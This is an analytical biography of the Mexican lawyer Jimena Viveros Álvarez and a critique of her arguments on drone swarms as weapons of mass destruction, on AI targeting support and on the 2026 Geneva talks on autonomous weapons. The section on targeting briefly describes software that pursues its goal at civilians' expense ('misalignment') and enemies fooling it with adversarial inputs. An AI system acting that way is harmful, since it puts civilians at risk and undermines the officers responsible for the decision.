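# Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez: Views on Military AI and Work on the UN Advisory Body on AI

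## Career, the Supreme Court post and the legal background

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who works on artificial intelligence, war and peace. She was a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of experts formed in October 2023 to advise on how the world should govern AI. For part of that time, she was also chief of staff and head legal adviser to a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court.

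Viveros is known for arguing that large swarms of drones that coordinate their movements are weapons of mass destruction, a class that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms. She is also known for arguing that armies should not rely on AI to choose their targets and that the world needs an international AI body with enforcement powers.

Viveros published the essays behind these positions in 2024. *Jimena Viveros*, a page by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), lists an April essay on drone swarms on Opinio Juris, a blog about international law; a September essay on targeting on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC); and a November essay on Opinio Juris about why the UN should govern AI. ICRAC is a network of scholars who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, and its page is the fullest biography of Viveros.

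### The post at the Supreme Court

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Viveros as chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice Loretta Ortiz. This is a rather free translation of her Spanish title, *Coordinadora de Ponencia*, which appears in *Varios CT-VT/A-20-2024* (2024), a ruling by the transparency committee of the Supreme Court (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación, or SCJN). A *ponencia* is the office of an individual justice, so the title literally means coordinator of the office.

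The post has a longer name in the SCJN's *Catálogo y definición de los puestos de la Suprema Corte de Justicia* (2016): *secretario de estudio y cuenta coordinador de ponencia*. A *secretario de estudio y cuenta* is a senior law clerk, so the two halves of the English title seem to match the two halves of the Spanish one. The coordinator ranks on level 11 of that catalogue, one step above the other senior clerks and one step below the court's directors general. (The justices are on level 2, under the chief justice.)

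Most of the work in such an office is drafting. The court assigns each case to one justice, whose clerks study the file and write a proposed judgment. The justice then presents it to the other justices, who debate it and vote. In a CV published by Mexico's electoral institute, INE, a former clerk similarly described writing draft judgments on the rights of women and children for one of the court's chambers. The coordinator organises this work, which presumably means assigning files and checking drafts before the justice sees them. The title "chief of staff" suggests more of a chain of command than formally exists. The SCJN explained in *Ponencia de la Ministra Lenia Batres Guadarrama* (2025), a notice about another justice's office, that these offices have no internal hierarchy and that everyone in them answers directly to the justice.

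A judgment from Ortiz's office therefore belongs to Ortiz and, once the justices have voted for it, to the court, and is not evidence of Viveros's views. The court papers and her biographies do not mention any work on AI in that post, so the expertise behind the three positions must come from elsewhere in her career.

Justice Loretta Ortiz Ahlf is also an international lawyer. According to INE's *Curriculum vitae*, she has taught public international law at the Escuela Libre de Derecho, a law school in Mexico City, since 1979. Her textbook on the subject reached its fifth edition in 2021. She earned a doctorate in Spain with a thesis on irregular migrants' access to justice. She sat in the lower house of Congress from 2012 to 2015 and on the Federal Judicial Council, which then administered the lower federal courts, from November 2019 to December 2021. The Senate appointed her to the Supreme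 Court on 23 November 2021, according to the minutes of a ceremonial session the following January (SCJN, 2022).

Mexico has since replaced its appointed judges with elected ones. Ortiz ran in the first judicial elections, in June 2025, and was one of the three sitting justices who won seats on the new nine-member court, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico's new Supreme Court takes the bench* (2025). She was still presenting cases in July 2026, when the SCJN (2026) listed an appeal from her office.

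The dates of Viveros's own service are less certain. She cannot have worked for Ortiz at the Supreme Court before 12 December 2021, when Ortiz took up the seat. The best evidence is the transparency committee's ruling of 5 June 2024, because it treated Viveros as a serving official of the court without relying on a biography. The author note accompanying the September 2024 essay, the ICRC's *Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez*, still gives the post as hers. By 31 January 2026 the coordinator was Victor Manuel Miranda Leyva, according to the SCJN's *Estructura Ocupacional* (2026), a staff list for Ortiz's office.

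Viveros left the court at some point between September 2024 and the end of January 2026. There is slight evidence that this happened early in that period. A biography at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, puts the court post in the past, and the latest publication it lists is from November 2024. ICRAC's biography has nearly the same text but adds a guide published in March 2025. If the HCSS list was complete when it was posted, Viveros had left by around the start of 2025. This is a guess, because the list may have been out of date. No biography or court document gives a first or last day in the post.

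Opinio Juris' *Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez* is of limited help on the Supreme Court post. It has two author notes. One lists Viveros in the post and the other doesn't mention it, but the second note is a single sentence that omits most of her career.

### Earlier career and present roles

Before her Supreme Court post, by her own account, Viveros worked in several international institutions. ICRAC's biography lists the International Criminal Court and the two UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, all of which tried people for war crimes. It also lists the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that states comply with the chemical weapons treaty, and the UN mission in Colombia that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas. She says she also spent time at Lebanon's Supreme Court and worked for non-governmental organisations in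 Kenya, Cambodia and Palestine.

Her background fits her positions well. Someone who has worked at the OPCW has seen a weapons ban backed by inspections, and a lawyer from the war crimes tribunals will tend to ask who is responsible for an unlawful strike. But it is hard to tell how much her background explains her views, because the biographies give no job titles or dates for her international posts. "Various roles" could mean a few months in a junior position or several years in charge.

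In Mexico, Viveros held posts at director general level in the security ministry and in the Federal Tax and Finance Prosecutor's Office, the finance ministry's legal arm. She also worked at the Federal Judicial Council, apparently as chief of staff and head legal adviser there too. Ortiz sat on the council from 2019 to 2021, so the two may well have worked together before either reached the Supreme Court, although the biographies do not name Viveros's boss there.

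Viveros Álvarez has a law degree from the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City and a master's in public international law from Leiden. She had not finished her doctorate at Cologne University at the time of the latest biography. Her thesis, under the international lawyer Claus Kreß, is on how AI and autonomous weapons affect the law of international peace and security.

Viveros now runs IQuilibriumAI, a consultancy she founded that advises on AI in peace and security, humanitarian and rule-of-law questions. She is also president of the HumAIne Foundation, founder of a platform for the Global South, and a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government started in 2023. Her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Jimena Viveros*, lists her as a member of two expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability.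 Her work at the consultancy does not show when she left the court, because a 2024 OECD conference biography, also titled *Jimena Viveros*, lists her in both jobs.

The institutions concerned support some of this. The UN lists Viveros as a member of the Advisory Body, the OECD lists her in its expert groups, and the Supreme Court's own committee dealt with her as a member of its staff. Her international posts, ministry posts, degrees, thesis, and role as co-lead for peace and security on the Advisory Body rest only on her own biographies. These appear on at least five websites, but whole sentences recur from site to site, so they probably all go back to a text that she supplied and count as one source. There is no particular reason to doubt that text.

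### The rules for an attack

All three of her positions rely on international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, regardless of who started the war. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Some states with large or active armies, including the United States and Israel, have never joined it. The three basic rules below still bind these states as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation.

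Suppose an army keeps artillery shells in a warehouse at the edge of a town, with a bakery on one side and a block of flats on the other. The enemy wants to bomb the warehouse.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. A building is a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse meets this test because it holds shells, but the bakery does not. If the army moves the shells out overnight, the warehouse becomes a civilian building again, though it looks the same from above. People can change status too. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in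 doubt must treat a person as a civilian. A system that recognises things by their appearance can therefore label every object correctly and still misjudge what may lawfully be attacked.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If bombing a warehouse would probably kill forty people in nearby flats and destroy only a few crates of old ammunition, the attack is unlawful. If the warehouse holds all the shells for an assault at dawn, the answer is less clear. The treaty has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and two honest commanders might disagree about the same attack. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander could have known beforehand, not by how many people died. Proportionality is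 therefore difficult to delegate to software, because there is no agreed right answer to train or test it on.

Precaution is the duty to take every feasible step to spare civilians. In the example, the attacker should check that the shells are still there, pick a smaller bomb if it would be enough, choose an hour when the flats are emptiest, and warn the residents if circumstances permit. The attacker must also call the strike off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, which requires someone who is still watching and can stop the weapon.

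These three rules govern each attack. Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, before an army has a weapon. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. For example, an army might want to buy a laser to dazzle enemy drivers. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, so the reviewers would need to know whether the beam would do that at the distances where soldiers will use it. The army could buy the laser only if it dazzles without blinding, perhaps with instructions about range.

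Article 36 is a weak safeguard because each state reviews its own weapons. No outside body checks the review, and no rule obliges a state to publish it. The United States, which is outside the treaty, reviews new weapons under its own military regulations. Software is harder to review than a weapon such as a laser because a targeting program may behave differently after its makers retrain it on new data. Lawyers disagree about how large a change has to be before the review must start again. They also disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it is not, it may reach the battlefield without any review.

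### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

That last dispute depends on a distinction that recurs throughout Viveros's work on the military. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone might circle over an area listening for radar signals and dive on the first transmitter that matches its list. A person launches the drone and chooses the area and the list, but nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. The definition does not require AI, since a fairly simple sensor and a rule are enough.

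A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human who makes the final decision. It might combine drone video with intercepted phone calls and mark a house as a probable command post. An officer then reviews the evidence and approves or rejects a strike. If the officer approves, a pilot, not the software, carries it out. Her essay on drone swarms is mainly about the first kind of technology, while her essay on targeting is mainly about decision support systems, so a valid objection to one may not apply to the other.

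In practice, the boundary between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. Both can use the same image-recognition program, and the only difference may be a step in which a human presses "approve". Without that step, the decision support system becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Even with it, an officer who has twenty seconds per target and a hundred targets a day may approve whatever the system proposes.

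The step matters legally because the duties of precaution fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. When a decision support system is used, someone still decides on each strike, however hurriedly. Whoever launches the circling drone makes that decision at launch, perhaps hours before the strike, and has to judge distinction and proportionality before anyone has found the target.

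## Autonomous weapons and the claim that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

### The accountability gap

Suppose the circling drone mistakes an airport's weather radar for a military one and kills three technicians. A court cannot try the drone, the officer who launched it may have had good reason to trust its target list, and the programmers had never heard of the airport. Lawyers call the difficulty of finding someone to hold responsible for such deaths the accountability gap, and Viveros published a book about it in 2021.

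The main reply is that the people who use a weapon, and the state they serve, remain responsible for what it does. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander still has to make sure that a use of force is lawful and answers for it. In 2019, states also agreed by consensus that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI). A state also owes reparation for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

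This reply seems right about states but only partly right about individuals. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and an officer who launched the drone after honest tests had neither. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but that rule does not apply here because a drone cannot commit a crime. The same gap in individual responsibility exists when a guided missile malfunctions, but it may arise more often with autonomous weapons because they can pick the wrong target while working as designed.

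Viveros holds that AI makes these weapons inherently unpredictable. This complicates her argument, because greater unpredictability makes it easier to blame the person who launches one. An officer who knows a weapon is unpredictable and still launches it over a town is taking a known risk with civilian lives, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

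### The argument about swarms

In April 2024, Viveros Álvarez argued in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that autonomous weapons become far more dangerous in large numbers. She defines a drone swarm as a large group of autonomous weapons that must share information and act as one, though some of the drones may carry only cameras. Her examples are 103 small Perdix drones that the United States tested in 2016 and a swarm that Israel used in May 2021. The Israeli drones only located Hamas militants and passed their positions to missile crews on the ground.

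Viveros Álvarez starts from a 1977 UN General Assembly resolution that defines weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. To work out what these weapons have in common, she turns to two judges of the International Court of Justice. One wrote that nuclear weapons can kill millions in a single use, and both wrote that such weapons cannot meet the standards of humanitarian law.

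In her view, large swarms share both features. A swarm can grow from a few drones to thousands, and its capacity to kill grows with it, so a large enough swarm would pass any threshold. At that size no operator can keep track of every drone, so the swarm becomes unpredictable. Errors can also spread: if one drone misidentifies a school bus as a target and transmits the error to the others, they may attack more school buses. She concludes that large swarms are indiscriminate and disproportionate by nature, and that they could never pass an Article 36 review.

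Zachary Kallenborn, a security consultant, had already made much of this case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Kallenborn's category is narrower, covering only armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones both move and choose targets by themselves. Viveros is less consistent. She describes swarms as consisting of autonomous weapons, yet includes swarms in which a human operator controls each drone from a ground station. Kallenborn also acknowledges that the harm depends on the defences, which might be as simple as nets. In the later *In Defense of 'WMD'*, Kallenborn concedes that swarms are unlikely to match the largest nuclear weapons and ranks them with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones.

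### Comparing a swarm with an atomic bomb

The two judges are weak authorities because both were dissenting. In 1996, when Judge Shahabuddeen wrote about killing millions, the court itself declined to say that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. In 2016, when Judge Cançado Trindade wrote, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. A dissent can persuade, but it is not a ruling. Shahabuddeen's figure is also an awkward one for Viveros, since no swarm that she or Kallenborn describes could kill millions. (Neither could most chemical weapons.)

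The size a swarm would need to meet the 1977 definition depends on how many drones get past the defences and how many people each one kills. As an illustration, suppose that half get through and each of those kills two people, so that the number of deaths equals the number of drones. Kallenborn's baseline swarm of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as one hand grenade, would then kill 1,000 people. A swarm of 5,000 would match the higher estimates of deaths in Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on Halabja. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki killed at least 39,000 people, according to the lower figure Kallenborn gives. Matching that would take 39,000 drones, or 390,000 if only a tenth got through and each of those killed one person.

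The largest example Kallenborn could cite was a 2018 light show in which the chip maker Intel flew 2,018 drones. The drones followed planned routes and chose no targets.

A swarm of several thousand drones might well count as comparable to a chemical weapon, but an atomic bomb is a much harder standard to meet. The grenades on 39,000 drones would hold about seven tonnes of explosive, whereas the Nagasaki bomb had the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. The swarm could kill as many people as the bomb did and leave the city standing, and the 1977 resolution does not settle whether "destructive effect" means deaths alone.

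Scalability is a bigger problem for the claim that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. If a weapon qualifies because it could kill many people when used in large numbers, then artillery and rifles qualify too. American incendiary bombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, and governments still treat incendiaries as conventional weapons.

Viveros could answer that a swarm, unlike a barrage, is a single weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty talks in Geneva, gives this some support. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons", which seems to fit a networked swarm. But modern artillery batteries also share target data over networks. The number of people needed is probably a better way to distinguish the two. A barrage that kills thousands needs hundreds of soldiers,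 some of whom may refuse. If one person could launch 10,000 drones that pick their own victims, a small group could do what now takes an army. That would make swarms more like biological weapons than artillery, but only if the drones are fully autonomous. This condition favours Kallenborn's narrower category.

### Control and the school bus

Viveros is surely right that nobody can supervise thousands of drones one by one, but a swarm may still be predictable. A gunner does not steer the fragments of a shell either, but knows roughly where they will go. The operator of a swarm can limit where and how long it flies and what kinds of object it attacks. Pollard, in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, gives the example of a swarm programmed to attack only enemy tanks, which might comply with the rule of distinction. Kallenborn adds that warships on the open sea are easier to tell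 from civilian vessels than soldiers are from civilians on land.

"Inherently indiscriminate" is therefore too strong for large swarms as a class. The description is much more convincing for a swarm that hunts people in a city, where the software would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle through smoke and recognize that a soldier is wounded. Kallenborn thought that doing this reliably might take nearly human-level AI, and doubted that such AI would arrive soon, if ever. His forecast about the software looks much less reliable now.

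Designers could partly address the school bus example by requiring three drones to identify a target separately before any of them attacks. If each drone mislabels one bus in a hundred, and the errors are independent, all three will mislabel the same bus only once in a million times. But the errors would probably not be independent, because drones in a swarm are likely to run the same software on similar cameras. If one drone mislabels a bus, the others will tend to mislabel it too, even if they never communicate. The danger is real, but it comes from the shared software at least as much as from the communication that Viveros blames.

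### What the label would change

Even if states accepted the label, little would follow automatically, as Viveros partly admits, because no treaty bans weapons of mass destruction as a class. Separate treaties cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, however, use the general phrase without defining it, and forbid states to place such weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor. Viveros expects both to apply to swarms immediately, but the states in those treaties would first have to agree with her classification. Tying swarms to the treaties also carries a risk. Kallenborn notes that swarms could be useful in space and on the seabed, and that a state that left a treaty to deploy them might then put nuclear weapons there too.

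Viveros hopes mainly that calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would stigmatise them. Kallenborn has some evidence that stigma matters. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17 per cent of respondents favoured American military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent would favour it if Syria used chemical weapons on its civilians. But the pollsters asked specifically about chemical weapons. People have feared poison gas since the First World War, and a new label probably would not transfer this fear to drones.

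Critics of the term "weapon of mass destruction," whose objections Kallenborn tries to answer, say it is vague, open to political abuse, and applied to weapons of very different power. They argue that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it led Americans to fear Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons as if they were nuclear. A survey by the researcher Seth Carus found twenty definitions in use within the US government alone. Adding swarms would make the term vaguer, since Viveros doesn't say how many drones would make a swarm a weapon of mass destruction. Any threshold would also invite evasion, and Kallenborn admits that an adversary facing a limit of 1,000 drones might build a swarm of 999.

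Viveros also argues that deploying a weapon of mass destruction would amount to a crime against humanity, because such weapons cause widespread harm by definition. This goes too far, because the crime requires a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, so "widespread" describes the attack on civilians, not the reach of the weapon. If an army sent 5,000 drones against a tank division in the desert and killed only soldiers, that would not be a crime against humanity, however many died, and it might be lawful.

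The charge would be much stronger if the army released the same swarm over a city. As Viveros points out, judges can infer from the use of an indiscriminate weapon that civilians were the real target. She is also right that crimes against humanity, unlike war crimes, do not require an armed conflict, so a government that turned a swarm on its own protesters could face the charge.

Pollard addresses many of the same dangers without labelling swarms weapons of mass destruction. If a commander orders a swarm to kill all males of military age, for example, Pollard treats the attack as a bombardment under Additional Protocol I and judges it from the moment the commander authorises it. On that basis, a significant number of swarm deployments would already be unlawful. This approach seems better than the label because it does not condemn swarms that target only tanks and does not require agreement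 on what counts as mass destruction.

Viveros has sometimes been more cautious. At a panel in December 2024, she said that swarms "could have the potential" to be weapons of mass destruction, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). That claim is much easier to defend than the conclusion of her essay, where she calls swarms the newest weapons of mass destruction.

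### The treaty Viveros wants

Her essay ends by proposing a ban on drone swarms within a wider treaty on autonomous weapons. At the December 2024 panel, she called for that treaty to be binding and ready by 2026, the date the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had set. She also wanted a central authority to oversee it.

The treaty would follow the two-tier approach, banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and placing limits and requirements on all others. A swarm that targets people in cities might fall under the ban, while one that attacks warships might remain legal within a set area and for a set time. Viveros would apparently ban both if the swarms were large enough. Bruun and colleagues report that support for the two tiers is growing, but states still disagree about which weapons belong in each.

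States that oppose a new treaty say existing law is sufficient, and they would rather clarify how it applies to autonomous weapons. Their argument has some merit, because a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful, and the upper tier would mostly repeat that. The United States largely prefers to leave controls to each state, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. But each state now reviews its own weapons, and a treaty could settle at least some cases in advance.

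Definitions are another difficulty. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly because they feared that looser wording would include guided missiles. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance because, as Kallenborn points out, full autonomy exists mainly in code. At the December 2024 panel, the former US cyber ambassador Chris Painter doubted that rival powers could agree on a treaty within two years while the technology was changing so fast. Ram Mohan, a technology executive, wanted much more research and simulation first, and warned that premature rules could do more harm than good.

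If the practical objection to autonomous weapons is that they make errors, better software might solve the problem. Hinds, the ICRC lawyer, has a moral objection and thinks that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is wrong, whatever the quality of the software. Viveros took the same view in Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), the transcript of a panel in New York. But this view is hard to reconcile with her version of the two-tier approach. Her ban would not cover a machine that killed people without ever breaking humanitarian law, even though it would still be making the decisions she wants to keep from machines.

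### The Geneva talks and their outcome in 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an "instrument", but its mandate left open whether the instrument should be binding. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block an agreement.

At the New York panel in November 2025, Viveros said that 20 states had jointly declared that September that they would take the issue outside the convention, and that the General Assembly was next. Bruun and colleagues instead describe a joint statement that Brazil delivered that month on behalf of 42 states. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes that statement as expressing readiness to move towards "negotiations within the CCW", the same convention.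 Viveros may have meant another declaration, but neither account mentions one, and most states then still preferred to keep the talks in Geneva, under the convention.

The expert group held its last two sessions in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on the last day. The report included an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

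The Washington Post then reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the text on the final day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post found that they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The Post also reported, according to 谭's article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), that the two states removed requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that each brought about ten lawyers, which left smaller delegations struggling to keep up. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

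The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Seven of them, including Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines.

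*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold works for the advocacy group Lex International. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions. They first dropped their demand for a binding protocol and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

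States now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument, again by consensus, that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favourably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Viveros's deadline has passed without a treaty or even formal negotiations on one, so Painter was right to doubt it.

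The General Assembly, her fallback, does not need consensus and has already adopted three resolutions on these weapons. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Either way, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Kallenborn counts 32 that stayed out of the landmine treaty, including China, Russia and the United States. At the December 2024 panel, the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman defended the Geneva talks on the grounds that including the large military powers makes agreement harder but would make any agreement more effective. A General Assembly treaty could come sooner, but the states best able to build swarms of thousands of drones could decline to join it.

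## The case against relying on AI to choose military targets

The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, but Viveros is more worried about decision support systems. At the Carnegie Council panel in November 2025, she called them "the most dangerous systems". She said armies already use them, with very bad consequences, and that people delegate decisions to them more easily and on a larger scale.

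This ranking is surprising, because a system that needs a human's approval ought to be safer than one that doesn't. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Viveros Álvarez had already explained why she puts so little trust in that approval.

### From data to a strike

In her main example, a hypothetical army wants to find people who collaborate with known enemy commanders. Its software combines surveillance, intercepted messages, photographs, social media contacts and the places people visit, then looks for patterns like those in its training data. The software recommends bombing a building where a suspect lives, and an officer approves the strike.

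Training data that lacks variety can bias the software, leading it to single out members of one ethnic group or treat every civilian man as a combatant. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a developer who assumes that using prepaid phone cards is a sign of belonging to the enemy and forgets that migrant workers use them too.

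Bias can also cause software to miss civilians. If the data includes few wheelchair users, software that counts the civilians near a target may leave them out, and the officer will judge the attack using too low a count. This may be harder to catch than a false accusation, because nothing appears on the screen for the officer to question. Better data would help, but Bruun and Bo point out that collecting it means more surveillance of the local population. Viveros also worries about models trained on the output of other models, which she calls a black box within a black box.

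Next, the software matches patterns. It may flag someone because of a real but meaningless link to a combatant, such as having gone to the same school or sharing an acquaintance. It may also hallucinate a link that doesn't exist. Viveros also describes brittleness, which is poor performance in situations unlike the training data. If enemy fighters misuse one ambulance, for example, the software might start to treat all ambulances as targets, although only that one could have lost its legal protection. In an adversarial attack, an enemy feeds the software inputs designed to fool it, perhaps so that it labels a civilian building as military.

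Not all software has all of these flaws. A program that counts phone calls between suspects may be biased, but it won't invent a call the way a language model might. Viveros writes about "AI" in general, so it is hard to tell which of her warnings apply to a particular system.

The software may recommend attacks that serve its goal at the expense of something else its users care about, a problem known as misalignment. If the goal is to eliminate combatants, it may propose bombing a combatant's building however many neighbours would die. A programmer could add a limit on civilian deaths, but proportionality has no formula, so whoever chose the limit would be making a legal judgement about attacks nobody had yet planned. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, similarly argue in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) that the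 assessments humanitarian law requires cannot be converted into numbers.

These errors kill people only when an officer acts on them, so the argument depends heavily on whether officers catch them. Viveros expects officers to miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Time pressure and a military habit of preferring action to inaction make this worse. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) describes some related effects. An officer who first sees an estimate of five civilian deaths may stay close to that figure even after new information points to twenty. Officers who rarely judge proportionality unaided may also lose the ability to do it.

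Automation bias is well documented, but it is not equally strong in everyone. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not officers approving strikes. The result still suggests that training could help, although training does not give an officer more time.

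### The number of targets

Viveros also argues that AI can propose targets so quickly that even a low error rate would put thousands of civilian lives at risk. She gives no error rate for any system, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

If 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, an army that receives 100 proposals will have 5 wrong ones, and an army that receives 20,000 will have 1,000. Halving the error rate would still leave 500. The software would have to be wrong only once in 4,000 proposals to bring the number back to 5.

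The longer list is also harder to check. Officers would need 20,000 hours to spend an hour on each of 20,000 proposals, but only about 111 hours to spend twenty seconds on each. If 1,000 of the proposals are wrong, and an hour's review catches 80 per cent of them while a twenty-second review catches 10 per cent, officers will approve 200 wrong targets after the longer review and 900 after the shorter one. An army would therefore find it hard to review proposals carefully enough to use the software safely while keeping the speed that makes it attractive.

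In Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If the 90 per cent accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a death toll. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

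Accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct. Viveros Álvarez distrusts them because some systems keep learning, so their error rates keep changing. A simpler problem is that fighters are usually a small minority. In a city of a million people, 10,000 of them fighters, software that finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilians would list 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. More than half the people on its list would be civilians, even though it classified almost 99 per cent of the city correctly.

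However, the scale argument holds only if the longer list leads the army to attack more people than it otherwise would. If the army in the example with 20,000 proposals would have attacked that many targets anyway, with a human error rate of 10 per cent, it would have made 2,000 mistakes without the software and 1,000 with it.

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, gives a reason to expect this in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024). Schwarz argues that once a system is widespread, people stop asking whether to use it and start asking how to use it more. An army might then move from recognising known targets to "discovering" suspects. Schwarz cites as a precedent the "disposition matrix", which the United States used to produce targets in the war on terror. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy rather than measurement.

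### Comparison with human targeting

People also choose wrong targets without software. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook the driver for a bomber and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The important question is whether officers make fewer mistakes with a decision support system than without one. Viveros's statement that AI "will never be perfect", for which her source is apparently a post on the blogging site Medium, does not help answer it.

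Software might also protect civilians in ways that a busy staff could not. Zhou and Greipl suggest that it could gather public information about where civilians are, recommend the weapon likely to harm the fewest of them, and recognise protective emblems. It could also map how infrastructure is connected, so that an officer would know that bombing a power station would cut power to a hospital. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the UN in 2025, adds that better targeting might reduce friendly fire and that good records might show who was responsible for a strike. These are mostly possibilities so far, and Zhou and Greipl find that militaries have largely neglected tools made specifically to protect civilians.

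Zhou and Greipl would restrict the systems instead of rejecting them. They think officers should be able to check a recommendation against another source and have enough time to do so. Armies might limit the software to certain tasks or places, and might have to restrict systems that keep learning during use. Zhou and Greipl are especially wary of software that recommends a course of action or predicts how dangerous a person is, and they would keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons altogether.

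American policy researchers have made similar proposals. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends precautions commanders could take when using these systems. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls for reliability standards when armies buy such systems and training for the people who use them.

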